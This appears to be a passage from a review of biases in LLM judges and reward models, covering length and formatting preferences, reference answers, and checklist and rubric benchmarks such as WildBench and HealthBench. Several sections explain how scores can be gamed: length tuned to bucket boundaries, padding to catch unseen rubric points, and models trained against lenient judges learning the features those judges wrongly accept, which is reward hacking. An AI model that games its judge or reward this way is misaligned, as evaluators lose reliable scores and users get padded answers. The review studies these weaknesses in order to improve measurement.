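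RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the trained models' performance on tests of mathematics, code and safety, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, which doesn't control style. Style-resistant reward models plausibly train less verbose language models, but this experiment is only weak evidence for this. Liu and colleagues warn that the relationship may not hold for other base models and training methods.

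### Padding compared with missing content

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested current judges' preference for length with two kinds of pairs. In the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash lengthened answers from about 64 words to about 178 without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut answers of about 485 words to roughly 40% of their length. The longer answer in these pairs is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

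In the notation of the opening section, a preference for the expanded answer reflects only b₁, the unearned credit for length. A preference for the complete answer over the truncated one also reflects c, the value of the missing content. A judge that always chose the longer answer would score perfectly on the truncation pairs, so those pairs can't reveal length bias by themselves.

The table shows results for a minimal prompt and for a combined strategy, in which the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step. Soumik ran the combined strategy twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time, and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. The padding score is the share of expansion pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column shows agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

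| Judge | Padding score, minimal → combined | Chose the complete answer, minimal prompt (%) | Agreement with humans, minimal → combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.32 | 100 | 66.0 → 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.36 | 100 | 63.5 → 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 100 | 58.0 → 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.28 | 96 | 65.0 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 → +0.56 | 88 | 65.0 → 69.5 |

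All five judges recognized missing content, but only some rewarded padding under the minimal prompt. Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference, because the standard error with 50 pairs can be as large as 0.14. The data therefore do not establish Soumik's claim that Claude prefers concise answers.

The combined strategy substantially raised three judges' agreement with humans, but it also made all three more favorable to padding, perhaps because the human voters liked longer answers too. None of Soumik's strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, reversing the order of the answers lowered GPT-4o's score by 11 points because it turned correct verdicts into ties.

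Formatting had a larger effect than length for most of the judges. Soumik paired a Markdown version of each answer with a plain-prose version and showed the judges each pair in both orders. On the same scale as the padding score, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.49 for Claude.

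Some of this preference could be justified, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to use. Soumik found a stronger preference for Markdown in mathematics and factual questions than in creative writing. To check, Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% for Claude and 53% for GPT-4o.

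The gap for Gemini is large enough to be convincing even with so few readings. But the two readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, one of them had designed the study, and a third person's answers were thrown out because they always chose the first response. This check shows that some judges overvalue Markdown, but it can't measure by how much.

### A formatting preference that changes with length

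Even a well-controlled experiment on formatting may produce an estimate that doesn't apply elsewhere. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, gave three judges two versions of the same correct answer, one plain and one with a single Markdown bullet in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source. The table shows the share of cases in which each judge chose the bulleted version, by answer length.

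| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

DeepSeek preferred plain text for very short answers and Markdown for longer ones, while GLM's preference for Markdown weakened with length. An evaluator who tested DeepSeek only on short answers would get the direction of its bias wrong for long ones. Arena's style control has the same problem because its regression gives each formatting feature one coefficient regardless of answer length.

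However, the experiment formatted answers with only a single bullet, which isn't typical formatting. Ballı also always showed the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position could account for part of each score, and the short and long Turkish answers came from different models. The result is a good reason to test formatting at several lengths, but it doesn't show how judges respond to realistic documents.

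### When rewriting goes wrong

The rewriting method assumes that only style changes, but in practice content and length can change too. In the published Schrödinger example, the correct Markdown answer describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the atom's 50% chance of decay. The plain-text version omits all of these, although Liu and colleagues had told GPT-4o to remove the formatting without altering the content. Among the correct safety answers, the Markdown versions average 385 tokens and the detailed plain-text versions average 172, so a preference for the Markdown versions may have little to do with Markdown. In chat, the incorrect detailed answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, which leaves a length cue even in the normal cells.

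In 16 of Soumik's 50 expansion pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik therefore scored each pair by the answers' actual lengths, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer is not a padded version of the shorter one.

Ballı's own dataset had such a fault. A five-token limit meant for the judges' one-word verdicts also applied to the model that wrote the incorrect Turkish answers, so those answers averaged two words and many were just the start of a polite opening. GLM then chose the correct answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% in English. The gap remained when Ballı increased the number of items from 50 to 500 and disappeared when another model wrote the answers, which seemed to confirm an interaction between the writer and the judge. Ballı found the mistake by reading the raw answers. With the limit corrected, GLM chose correctly every time in a sample of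 80.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items in each condition before calculating anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one, since 0.7¹³ is about 0.01. This reading takes little effort compared with collecting the judgments.

### When the right length is part of the answer

A baseline matched on length can't penalize a model for writing too much. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, the instruction asks whether a short tweet is offensive, and the model under test replies with more than 575 words. Human voters preferred AlpacaEval's much shorter baseline answer, while the GPT-4 judge preferred the long one. When the baseline was also more than 500 words long, the humans and the judge agreed.

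The matched comparison gave voters no way to express their objection to the length, although Hu and colleagues present the result as a success for matching. A model that answers every yes-or-no question with an essay would be compared with a baseline that does the same. The matched win rate measures how good a model's answers are for their length, not whether that length suits the request. Users care about both, and an evaluator who wants to capture both would have to report a separate measure of whether the length is suitable.

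### What an optimizer can still gain

None of these studies trained a model to raise a matched score, so the likely weaknesses can only be inferred from the designs. AdapAlpaca does not control formatting. In Soumik's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Markdown score of +0.76, which means the formatted answer would win 88% of comparisons between answers with the same content, counting ties as half. The advantage over AdapAlpaca's baselines would probably be smaller because some of those answers are also formatted, but matching on length would not reduce it.

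A developer could also gain by training a model to stop just short of 200 words, the boundary between two length ranges. The evaluation compares a 195-word answer with baseline answers that average 146 words, but a 205-word answer with baseline answers that average 355. Narrower ranges would shrink this advantage but would require generating more baselines.

Prompting can also raise the matched score. The quality enhancement prompt gave GPT-4 Turbo a matched win rate of 57.8% and a length-controlled one of 49.4%, so only the matched score rates its answers above the baseline's. The win rate among human voters was 58.9%, close to the matched score. The voters may have recognized better answers, or they may have liked the same thorough manner that the judge did.

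RM-Bench has similar gaps. Liu and colleagues found a reward model that strongly preferred code without any explanation, and they suspect that others reward stock phrases such as "think step by step". The benchmark's three styles cover neither preference, so a reward model could score well on RM-Bench and still train a language model to write this way.

Each additional feature an evaluator matches on multiplies the number of baseline answers needed. Five length ranges, three levels of formatting and five tones make 75 combinations, and a baseline for each would require 60,375 answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. A regression needs only one more coefficient per feature, but the evaluator must again decide how much of each coefficient is bias.

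## Giving the judge a reference answer

Even when answers are matched on style, the judge still has to work out which one is better. An evaluator can make this easier by supplying a reference answer, a known good answer to the same question. The judge then checks whether each answer agrees with the reference, and headings or extra paragraphs should have little effect on that check.

One of MT-Bench's mathematics questions is to find f(2) when f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14. The correct value is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. Suppose answer A is just that calculation. Answer B restates the problem, works through three titled steps and ends with a summary, but it calculates 2³ as 6 and gets 24 − 18 − 14 = −8.

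An ordinary pairwise prompt has the judge pick the better answer. A typical version, printed in *TrustJudge* (2025), lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. It also includes an instruction to ignore length, but B still looks stronger on depth and detail, and a judge that doesn't calculate f(2) itself may rate B as equally accurate. With a reference solution in the prompt, the judge only has to check the final answers against it, 0 for A and −8 for B.

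*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference and c the candidate answer. An ideal judge marks c correct when it agrees with r and incorrect otherwise, whatever c looks like. Like any narrower grading instruction, a reference should reduce unearned credit for style, but it also leaves some qualities unmeasured. For example, two answers that reach the same result should get the same verdict, even if one explains it more clearly.

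The grading rules also affect whether longer answers score better. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*, told human graders to accept wordy answers and accurate extra information, but to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20". Under these rules, padding a correct answer doesn't raise its score. But when it is unclear how much detail the reference contains, a more detailed answer is less likely to be rejected, so some incentive for length remains.

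### The early result from MT-Bench

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to 10 mathematics questions. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. They counted a failure whenever it called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem step by step before grading, and 3 times when given a reference answer.

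GPT-4 wrote the reference itself in a separate call, without seeing the two answers, so the reference added no outside knowledge. It helped because GPT-4 could solve some problems alone that it got wrong when shown a mistaken answer, sometimes even when it reasoned step by step. The fall from 14 failures to 3 is convincing even with so few verdicts, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The experiment also didn't vary style, so it shows that references help a judge assess correctness, but not whether they reduce the effect of presentation on its verdicts.

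A reference answer that the judge writes itself will contain any mistakes the judge makes in solving the problem. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the GPT-4 references that MT-Bench supplies for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and found a wrong answer or invalid reasoning in 15 of them.

### Correct, wrong and self-written references

Krumdick and colleagues corrected those 40 references and had finance professionals write 160 new questions with answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each answer, rejecting it if any part was wrong. The table shows how well five judges agreed with the annotators (as Cohen's kappa) on which answer in a pair was correct. The left half covers questions the judge had answered correctly itself, and the right half covers questions it had got wrong.

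| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

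Writing its own reference helped every judge, but only on questions it could answer. Human references helped in every case, most of all when the judge didn't know the answer. Qwen, a small model, did at least as well with human references as GPT-4o did without them. The annotators also had the human references while marking, so part of the agreement between judges and annotators comes from using the same answer key. That matters less here than it would for essays, because the questions had unambiguous answers.

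Krumdick and colleagues varied the quality of the reference on questions GPT-4o could answer and averaged the agreement of all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference taken from a different question. With a reference edited to reach a wrong answer in the same style, it fell to 0.21, because the judges rejected many correct answers. A plausible but wrong reference is worse than none, and the source of a reference matters much less than whether it is correct.

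The judges sometimes detected that a reference was wrong and disregarded it. Lee and colleagues studied this in 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones and checking whether the verdicts followed the new reference. With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference it was given. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than 3 points on every dataset. Qwen-3-30B's accuracy fell by 49 points on the science questions, but the version that reasons before answering lost only 14.

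More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on science questions from 49 points to 34, but prompting it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

Many of these replacements, such as naming someone who never played football as the best goalkeeper, were absurd and would rarely appear in a real benchmark. More plausible wrong references caused smaller losses. The effect was also weaker for facts that change quickly, where the judge's own answer is less settled. This helps explain why the two studies differ. A judge will follow the expert's answer to a finance question if it has no settled answer of its own, but may not if it strongly favors a wrong one.

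Newer judges make few errors when given a verified answer, though the errors they make differ. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models judge 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with the correct answers provided. Average accuracy was 96.5%. But for 553 of the 600 items, the verdict treated as correct was the one that at least 90% of the judge setups had given, so the average could hardly have fallen below 90%, and an error shared by nearly all the judges would have counted as correct.

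Leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer, varied by up to 56 points between models. Two judges with equal accuracy can therefore give the same model different scores.

A strict judge can underestimate a model's accuracy. In a legal benchmark from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model judge compared GPT-4o's answers with official ones and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It wrongly accepted 0.9% of the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, so it scored GPT-4o's accuracy at about 62%, compared with 72% from the raters. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific. A model that writes tersely would therefore lose points even when its answers are right.

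### When many answers are good

A single reference answer can mislead even on a factual question if the question has more than one reading. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by a judge that had a reference and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which roughly meant who played the girl in the 2003 film. The model took it to be about the characters in the story and answered that correctly. The judge ignored the reference and accepted the answer, which counts as an error, though a sensible reader would arguably do the same.

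This problem is larger for summaries, because two good summaries can select different facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested whether judges could find errors in summaries. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The judge scored 0.565 when it saw only the summary, 0.552 when it also saw a reference summary, and 0.769 when it saw the source article instead of the reference. The reference summary led the judge to reject correct sentences. On questions with one correct answer, however, a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference.

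Yet references can help with writing. *RAVEL* (2026) had a judge score pieces of writing and compared its preferences with people's. Without a reference, agreement was only 56% on the task of writing a complete text. The reference contributed more than any other part of the judge's setup, including the rubric. The two results are compatible if a judge can learn from a good example what quality looks like but not which facts are true.

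*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed breakdown by task. It has 438 instructions in 11 categories, a human-written answer to each instruction, and 1,752 pairs of model answers. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B agreed with them, and how much giving GPT-4 Turbo the human-written answer changed its agreement with them.

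| Task | Llama, no reference (%) | Llama, with reference (%) | Change for Llama (points) | Change for GPT-4 Turbo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied text | 64.8 | 73.0 | +8.2 | +4.2 |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8 | 73.8 | +7.0 | +0.7 |
| Generation (such as poems) | 64.1 | 70.3 | +6.2 | −0.8 |
| Extraction | 69.7 | 75.6 | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Combining several documents | 63.5 | 66.0 | +2.5 | −2.0 |
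| Classification | 66.0 | 68.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
| Rewriting | 73.4 | 75.4 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Summarization | 68.0 | 66.9 | −1.1 | +2.5 |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | −3.2 | +1.7 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | −5.0 | +2.8 |
| All tasks | 66.2 | 67.9 | +1.7 | +1.6 |

The overall gain is small. Both judges improved on extraction and on questions about a supplied text, where the answer is largely fixed, but their results differ on most of the open-ended tasks. With about 160 pairs per category, a change of two or three points may well be noise. The fact-checking result is odd, since a reference ought to help there. A much simpler method is to choose the answer whose text is more similar to the reference. This agreed with people 71.5% of the time, so the references held useful information that Llama did not use.

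*HREF* also measures length bias, as the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter one. When the Llama judge was given human references, its length bias fell to 1.4 points, and Lyu and colleagues decided that no further correction was needed. However, a rule that always picked the shorter answer agreed with people about 10 points more often than a rule that always picked the longer one. A judge that shared these people's preferences would have a negative length bias, so the Llama judge probably still gave longer answers too much credit.

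Human answers helped the judges as context but would have made a poor baseline. When Lyu and colleagues had the judges compare model answers directly with the human ones, every judge strongly preferred the model answers, probably because of their style.

### The reference as a style target

*HREF*'s leaderboard shows how a reference's own style can distort a score. For open questions, such as whether tomatoes contain MSG, *HREF* uses text similarity instead of a judge, and the answer closer to the human-written one wins. GPT4All-13B, an early and weak chatbot, beats the baseline, Llama 3.1 405B, on 90.2% of these questions but scores 9.9% across all tasks. DPO lowers Tülu 3 70B's score on these questions from 95.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 56.9%, although it raises the model's overall score from 23.6% to 42.8%.

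The most likely explanation is that the human answers are short and plain, and the weaker models write the same way. Always picking the shorter answer agreed with people on 61.6% of these pairs, slightly more than text similarity did (60.5%). A developer could probably rank higher on this part of the leaderboard by shortening answers without making them more accurate.

A model judge that checks for agreement in meaning should be less affected by this than a similarity score. But it can still treat the reference's level of detail as a requirement, as the legal judge seems to have done. Using several references of different lengths would reduce this tendency, but writing them would take several times as much work.

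### Training on a reference-based reward

A judge with a reference answer can also supply the reward for training. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, using references from DeepSeek-V3. The model scored 73.1 and 58.7 on two benchmarks, compared with 67.5 and 53.8 when the judge had no reference, and 53.9 and 42.2 for a version only distilled from DeepSeek-V3. Training with references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini also beat training without references. This is good evidence that references make the training signal more useful, but higher benchmark scores don't rule out some reward hacking.

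Wrongly accepting an answer does more harm in training than in a one-off evaluation. The legal judge wrongly accepted only about 3% of the incorrect answers. But if a judge with that error rate grades 16 attempts at a question the model can't solve, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.968¹⁶, or about 40%. When that happens, training reinforces only wrong answers. Random errors like these mostly slow learning. Errors that share a feature, such as a confident tone or a familiar layout, do more damage because the model can learn to produce that feature more and more often.

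Judges' errors appear to share some features. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model judges with experts on written mathematics solutions. The judges were too generous when the reasoning looked plausible or the final result was correct, and in two of the published cases, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too many marks. Specifying the final answer in a reference doesn't prevent this, because a wrong argument can still reach the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges accept their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The gap is particularly large when the judge uses its own reference or none, which is a concern for any training scheme in which a model grades itself.

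Human references reduced both wrongful acceptances and this self-preference. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests, detailed grading instructions lowered leniency by 29 points and hardly affected accuracy, while the amount of reasoning made little difference to either. Lee and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on cases where the reference contradicts the answer the judge would otherwise give, but they didn't test this. These experiments all used fixed sets of answers. A judge that wrongly accepts few of those answers could still wrongly accept more as a model trains against it, so a developer would need people to recheck a sample of accepted answers throughout training.

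### Where references fit, and what they cost

Reference answers suit questions that have one correct result but many ways of expressing it, such as calculations with explanations, questions about a document and problems in finance or law. If the result is a bare number, a program can compare it with the reference without a judge. For advice, summaries and creative writing, a reference works better as an example than as an answer key. Evaluators may get better results by turning it into a rubric or giving the judge the source material.

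Writing good references is slow. Krumdick and colleagues report that writing and verifying each finance question and its answer took about an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 20 working weeks to write references for AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, though many of them are easier. Having people verify model-written references takes less work, and the resulting agreement was only slightly lower (0.61 compared with 0.69). But if the judge model also wrote the references, this may add to its preference for its own answers.

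Evaluators also have to recheck references as laws, prices and office-holders change, because an outdated reference penalizes models that are up to date. References can leak into training data too, so Lyu and colleagues keep *HREF*'s 4,258 test questions and answers private and run the judge on their own machines.

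## Checklists and rubrics: WildBench and HealthBench

When a reference answer is of limited use, as with an essay, a travel plan or advice about a medicine, an evaluator can give the judge a checklist or rubric written for that request. WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots, uses checklists to guide an overall verdict. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, awards points for each rubric item and adds them up. Both now also correct for length.

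### WildBench's checklists

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 tasks in WildChat, a collection of one million conversations between users and chatbots. They removed very short and very long requests, near-duplicates, and tasks that three strong models all rated as easy, then reviewed the rest by hand. The requests average 979 characters, about six times as long as AlpacaEval's, which gives users more room to spell out what they want.

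GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each WildBench task, and the researchers reviewed the checklists by hand. In one task, a user wanted a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words about the effects of the G20 summit, with an extensive vocabulary, plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. The checklist covers whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words, uses poetic language, has a clear and logical structure, and includes the data, the history and the role of young people.

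This user asked for length and ornate language, so both count towards the quality of the answer. A plain 300-word summary would be worse, and a correction should not compensate it for being short. AlpacaEval's regression applies one length coefficient to all of a model's answers, so it can't adjust differently for this task. A checklist can include length as a criterion only in tasks where the user cares about it.

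The question about structure is more open to style bias, because a judge may take headings and bullet points as evidence of a clear structure. The user didn't ask for a clear structure, though most readers would want one. The wording of a checklist can therefore still allow style to affect the score.

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also has a lot of freedom in how it uses the checklist. It writes an analysis and then gives an overall verdict, rather than answering the questions one by one and totaling the results. Its prompt includes the instruction "do not limit your assessment to the checklist". This lets the judge credit good ideas that the checklist missed, but also reward an impressive layout that no question mentions.

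WildBench has two metrics. For the first, WB-Score, the judge rates a single answer S from 1 to 10, and Lin and colleagues rescale the rating as

S′ = 2(S − 5),

so that a borderline answer gets 0. The leaderboard shows ten times the average. GPT-4o's 65.3 therefore corresponds to an average rating of about 8.3, and Llama 2 7B's 27.6 to about 6.4. Most of the models fall within a narrow part of the judge's scale, which makes small biases important. An unearned half point from the judge is worth 10 points on the leaderboard, about the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. WB-Score has no length correction.

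For the second metric, WB-Reward, the judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The tested model gets 1 if its answer is much better, 0.5 if it is slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if it is slightly worse, and −1 if it is much worse. Lin and colleagues average the results against three baselines of different strengths (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2 70B), because a single baseline can give noisy or biased results.

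### Turning slight wins into ties

WB-Reward has an optional length penalty. It changes the judge's verdict from "slightly better" to a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Lin and colleagues recommend K = 500.

Suppose a model writes 3,300 characters and slightly beats all three baselines, whose answers have 2,600, 2,700 and 3,100 characters. Without the length penalty, its average reward is 0.5. With K = 500, the first two wins become ties because the gaps are 700 and 600 characters. The third win still counts because the gap is only 200, so the average falls to about 0.17. Similarly, a model that slightly loses to an answer more than 500 characters longer gets 0 instead of −0.5.

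This rule adjusts the results after judging, in a benchmark that otherwise relies on design. Changing K doesn't affect the answers the judge is given or its verdicts, and visitors to the leaderboard can set K. Unlike a regression, the rule doesn't require estimating a length effect, so it also works for a model that writes only long answers.

However, K only sets how much longer a narrow winner may be, and doesn't estimate the judge's bias. The rule removes a narrow win whether 600 extra characters are padding or a useful example, and it doesn't correct cases where length turned a slight win into a large one. A developer could avoid the penalty by staying within 500 characters of the baselines, or by writing answers that the judge rates much better.

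The rule also applies regardless of what is on the checklist. Suppose one G20 essay has 1,250 words and a rival has 1,000, and the judge rates the first slightly better because it meets the checklist's length requirement. At about six characters a word, the first essay is 1,500 characters longer, so the penalty turns its win into a tie and cancels the credit for meeting that requirement.

### Agreement with human votes

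Lin and colleagues tested WildBench by comparing its scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings for difficult English prompts. The table shows correlations for the 14 models that have scores on all the benchmarks, and for the top six of those models.

| Metric | Pearson, top 6 | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 0.472 | 0.554 | 0.376 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.865 | 0.952 | 0.960 |
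| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.892 | 0.951 | 0.924 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| WB-Reward, no penalty | 0.984 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| WB-Reward, K = 500 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.974 |

The WildBench paper emphasizes the top six models, where WildBench does best, because new models will mostly compete with those. That's a sensible reason, but six points are very few for a correlation. Over all 14 models, WB-Score has a slightly lower Pearson correlation with the Arena than either version of AlpacaEval, though WB-Reward still has a higher one.

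The length correction lowered AlpacaEval's rank correlation from 0.960 to 0.924 in this comparison of 14 models, whereas Dubois and colleagues found an improvement with 38. With only 14 models, a few changing rank can cause a drop of this size. Neither result is a very stable measure of how well the correction works.

Lin and colleagues tested the checklists' contribution by removing them from the WB-Score prompt. The correlation over all models fell from 0.925 to 0.905, so the checklists' gain was only 0.02. The main results give 0.940 for what appears to be the same quantity, WB-Score with checklists, and this unexplained gap of 0.015 is nearly as large as the gain. For 14 models, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.925 runs from about 0.78 to 0.98. The difference between the versions with and without checklists is less uncertain than that interval suggests, because both use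 the same models, but Lin and colleagues give no interval for the difference.

Since Arena's voters reward style themselves, the comparison would be weak evidence about style even with more models. A better test would give the judge plain and heavily formatted versions of the same answer, as Soumik did, once with the checklist and once without.

The evidence for K = 500 is weaker still. Lin and colleagues tried five settings, from 100 characters to no penalty, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation. In the table, the penalty raises one correlation by 0.003, lowers another by 0.004 and leaves the third unchanged. With a single baseline, the correlation among the top six models rises from 0.974 to 0.992 against GPT-4 Turbo and falls from 0.985 to 0.973 against Claude 3 Haiku.

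Choosing K to match voters' judgments also builds in their preference for length. Lin and colleagues more or less accept this when they suggest a smaller K for users who like concise answers and don't prioritize matching the Arena, so K is best understood as a setting for the user's taste in length.

### Verbose models that ranked low

Lin and colleagues describe WildBench as robust to length bias because some models that wrote long answers ranked low. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost the same average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters), but ranked 33rd and 5th among 40 models. Yi-1.5-6B wrote the fourth-longest answers and ranked 29th.

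These examples show that a model can't reach the top by length alone, but they don't rule out an effect of length. If the judge gave every long answer an extra half point, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B would both receive it, and the difference in quality would still separate them. Yi-1.5-6B might have ranked lower than 29th without its long answers. A more informative test would ask the same model for more or less detail, as Dubois and colleagues did, but Lin and colleagues report no such test.

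The September 2024 leaderboard lists ratings with and without length control. GPT-4o-mini, whose answers averaged 3,648 characters, ranked 12th of 61 models by raw rating but 18th with length control. Style control on Chatbot Arena also lowered its rank.

But the correction did more than lower the ratings of verbose models. Neo-7B-Instruct-ExPO, a small open model with some of the longest answers on the list (4,107 characters), gained 11 points. GPT-4o, at the top, lost 10, and Gemma 2B, at the bottom, gained 30. Extra ties probably pull all the ratings closer together, which obscures the effect of length. These ratings also start from the Arena's ratings and adjust them using WildBench's verdicts, so they can't independently confirm the Arena's results.

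### HealthBench: points for content

HealthBench (2025) gives the judge much less freedom. OpenAI had 262 physicians write rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, mostly between a chatbot and a patient or clinician. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark in Chinese, HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults such as invented clinical facts.

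A model judge, originally GPT-4.1, decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The score for conversation i is

sᵢ = (sum of the points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available).

The numerator includes any negative points, so a harmful answer can score below zero. HealthBench averages sᵢ over the conversations and limits the average to between 0 and 1. System cards multiply the result by 100.

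Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a page from an open collection of evaluation code, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she fears needles and low blood sugar. A response can earn up to 22 points, with 5 for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for invented clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation.

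A short answer that explains the reason for insulin and how to watch for low blood sugar would score (5 + 7)/22, or 55%. Adding a sentence that says modern pens have very fine needles would raise the score to 18/22, or 82%. Another sentence about checking doses with her doctor would bring it to 100%. If the longer answer also became too technical, it would lose 2 points and still score 91%.

Both added sentences would help this patient, so the higher score is deserved. A rubric is also less vulnerable to padding than an overall verdict. Repeating the explanation of insulin in a second paragraph meets no new criterion, so it adds no points if the judge applies the criteria as written.

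The model doesn't see the rubric, though, so the scoring favors responses that cover everything the rubric might contain. For example, a paragraph with a 20% chance of meeting a 5-point criterion and a 5% chance of triggering the 8-point deduction for invented information adds an average of 0.2 × 5 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6 points. Including it raises the expected score, even though four times out of five the physicians didn't think the information worth listing.

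HealthBench's mix of criteria strengthens this incentive. According to Inspect Evals, 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% the quality of communication and 4% following instructions. Few criteria can penalize an answer for being tiring to read. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%, while the models of April 2025 scored about 49%. Physicians tend not to write exhaustive replies, so part of this gap presumably reflects how much the answers cover rather than how sound the advice is.

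Points for minor items can also make up for a serious omission. In the insulin example, an answer that leaves out safety monitoring but includes everything else scores 68%. The short answer that covered monitoring scored 55%, and a physician might well prefer it. *ClinConsensus* partly avoids this problem by requiring an answer to reach a threshold of coverage. But it has 30 criteria for every case, so it probably encourages long answers at least as much.

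### OpenAI's length adjustment

In April 2026 OpenAI began to correct its HealthBench scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers may contain valuable information, but also have more chances to satisfy positive criteria. Developers could use length to raise scores without making a model more useful or safer, and needlessly long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians. The formula is

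adjusted score = raw score − k × (L − 2,000)/500,

where L is the length of the final answer in characters and k is the penalty for each extra 500 characters. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. Because every model has the same reference length, changing it would move all the adjusted scores up or down together and leave the gaps between models as they are.

The penalty k is 2.99 points for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations. It is 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which covers 34 critical behaviors on which physicians strongly agree, and 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for clinicians.

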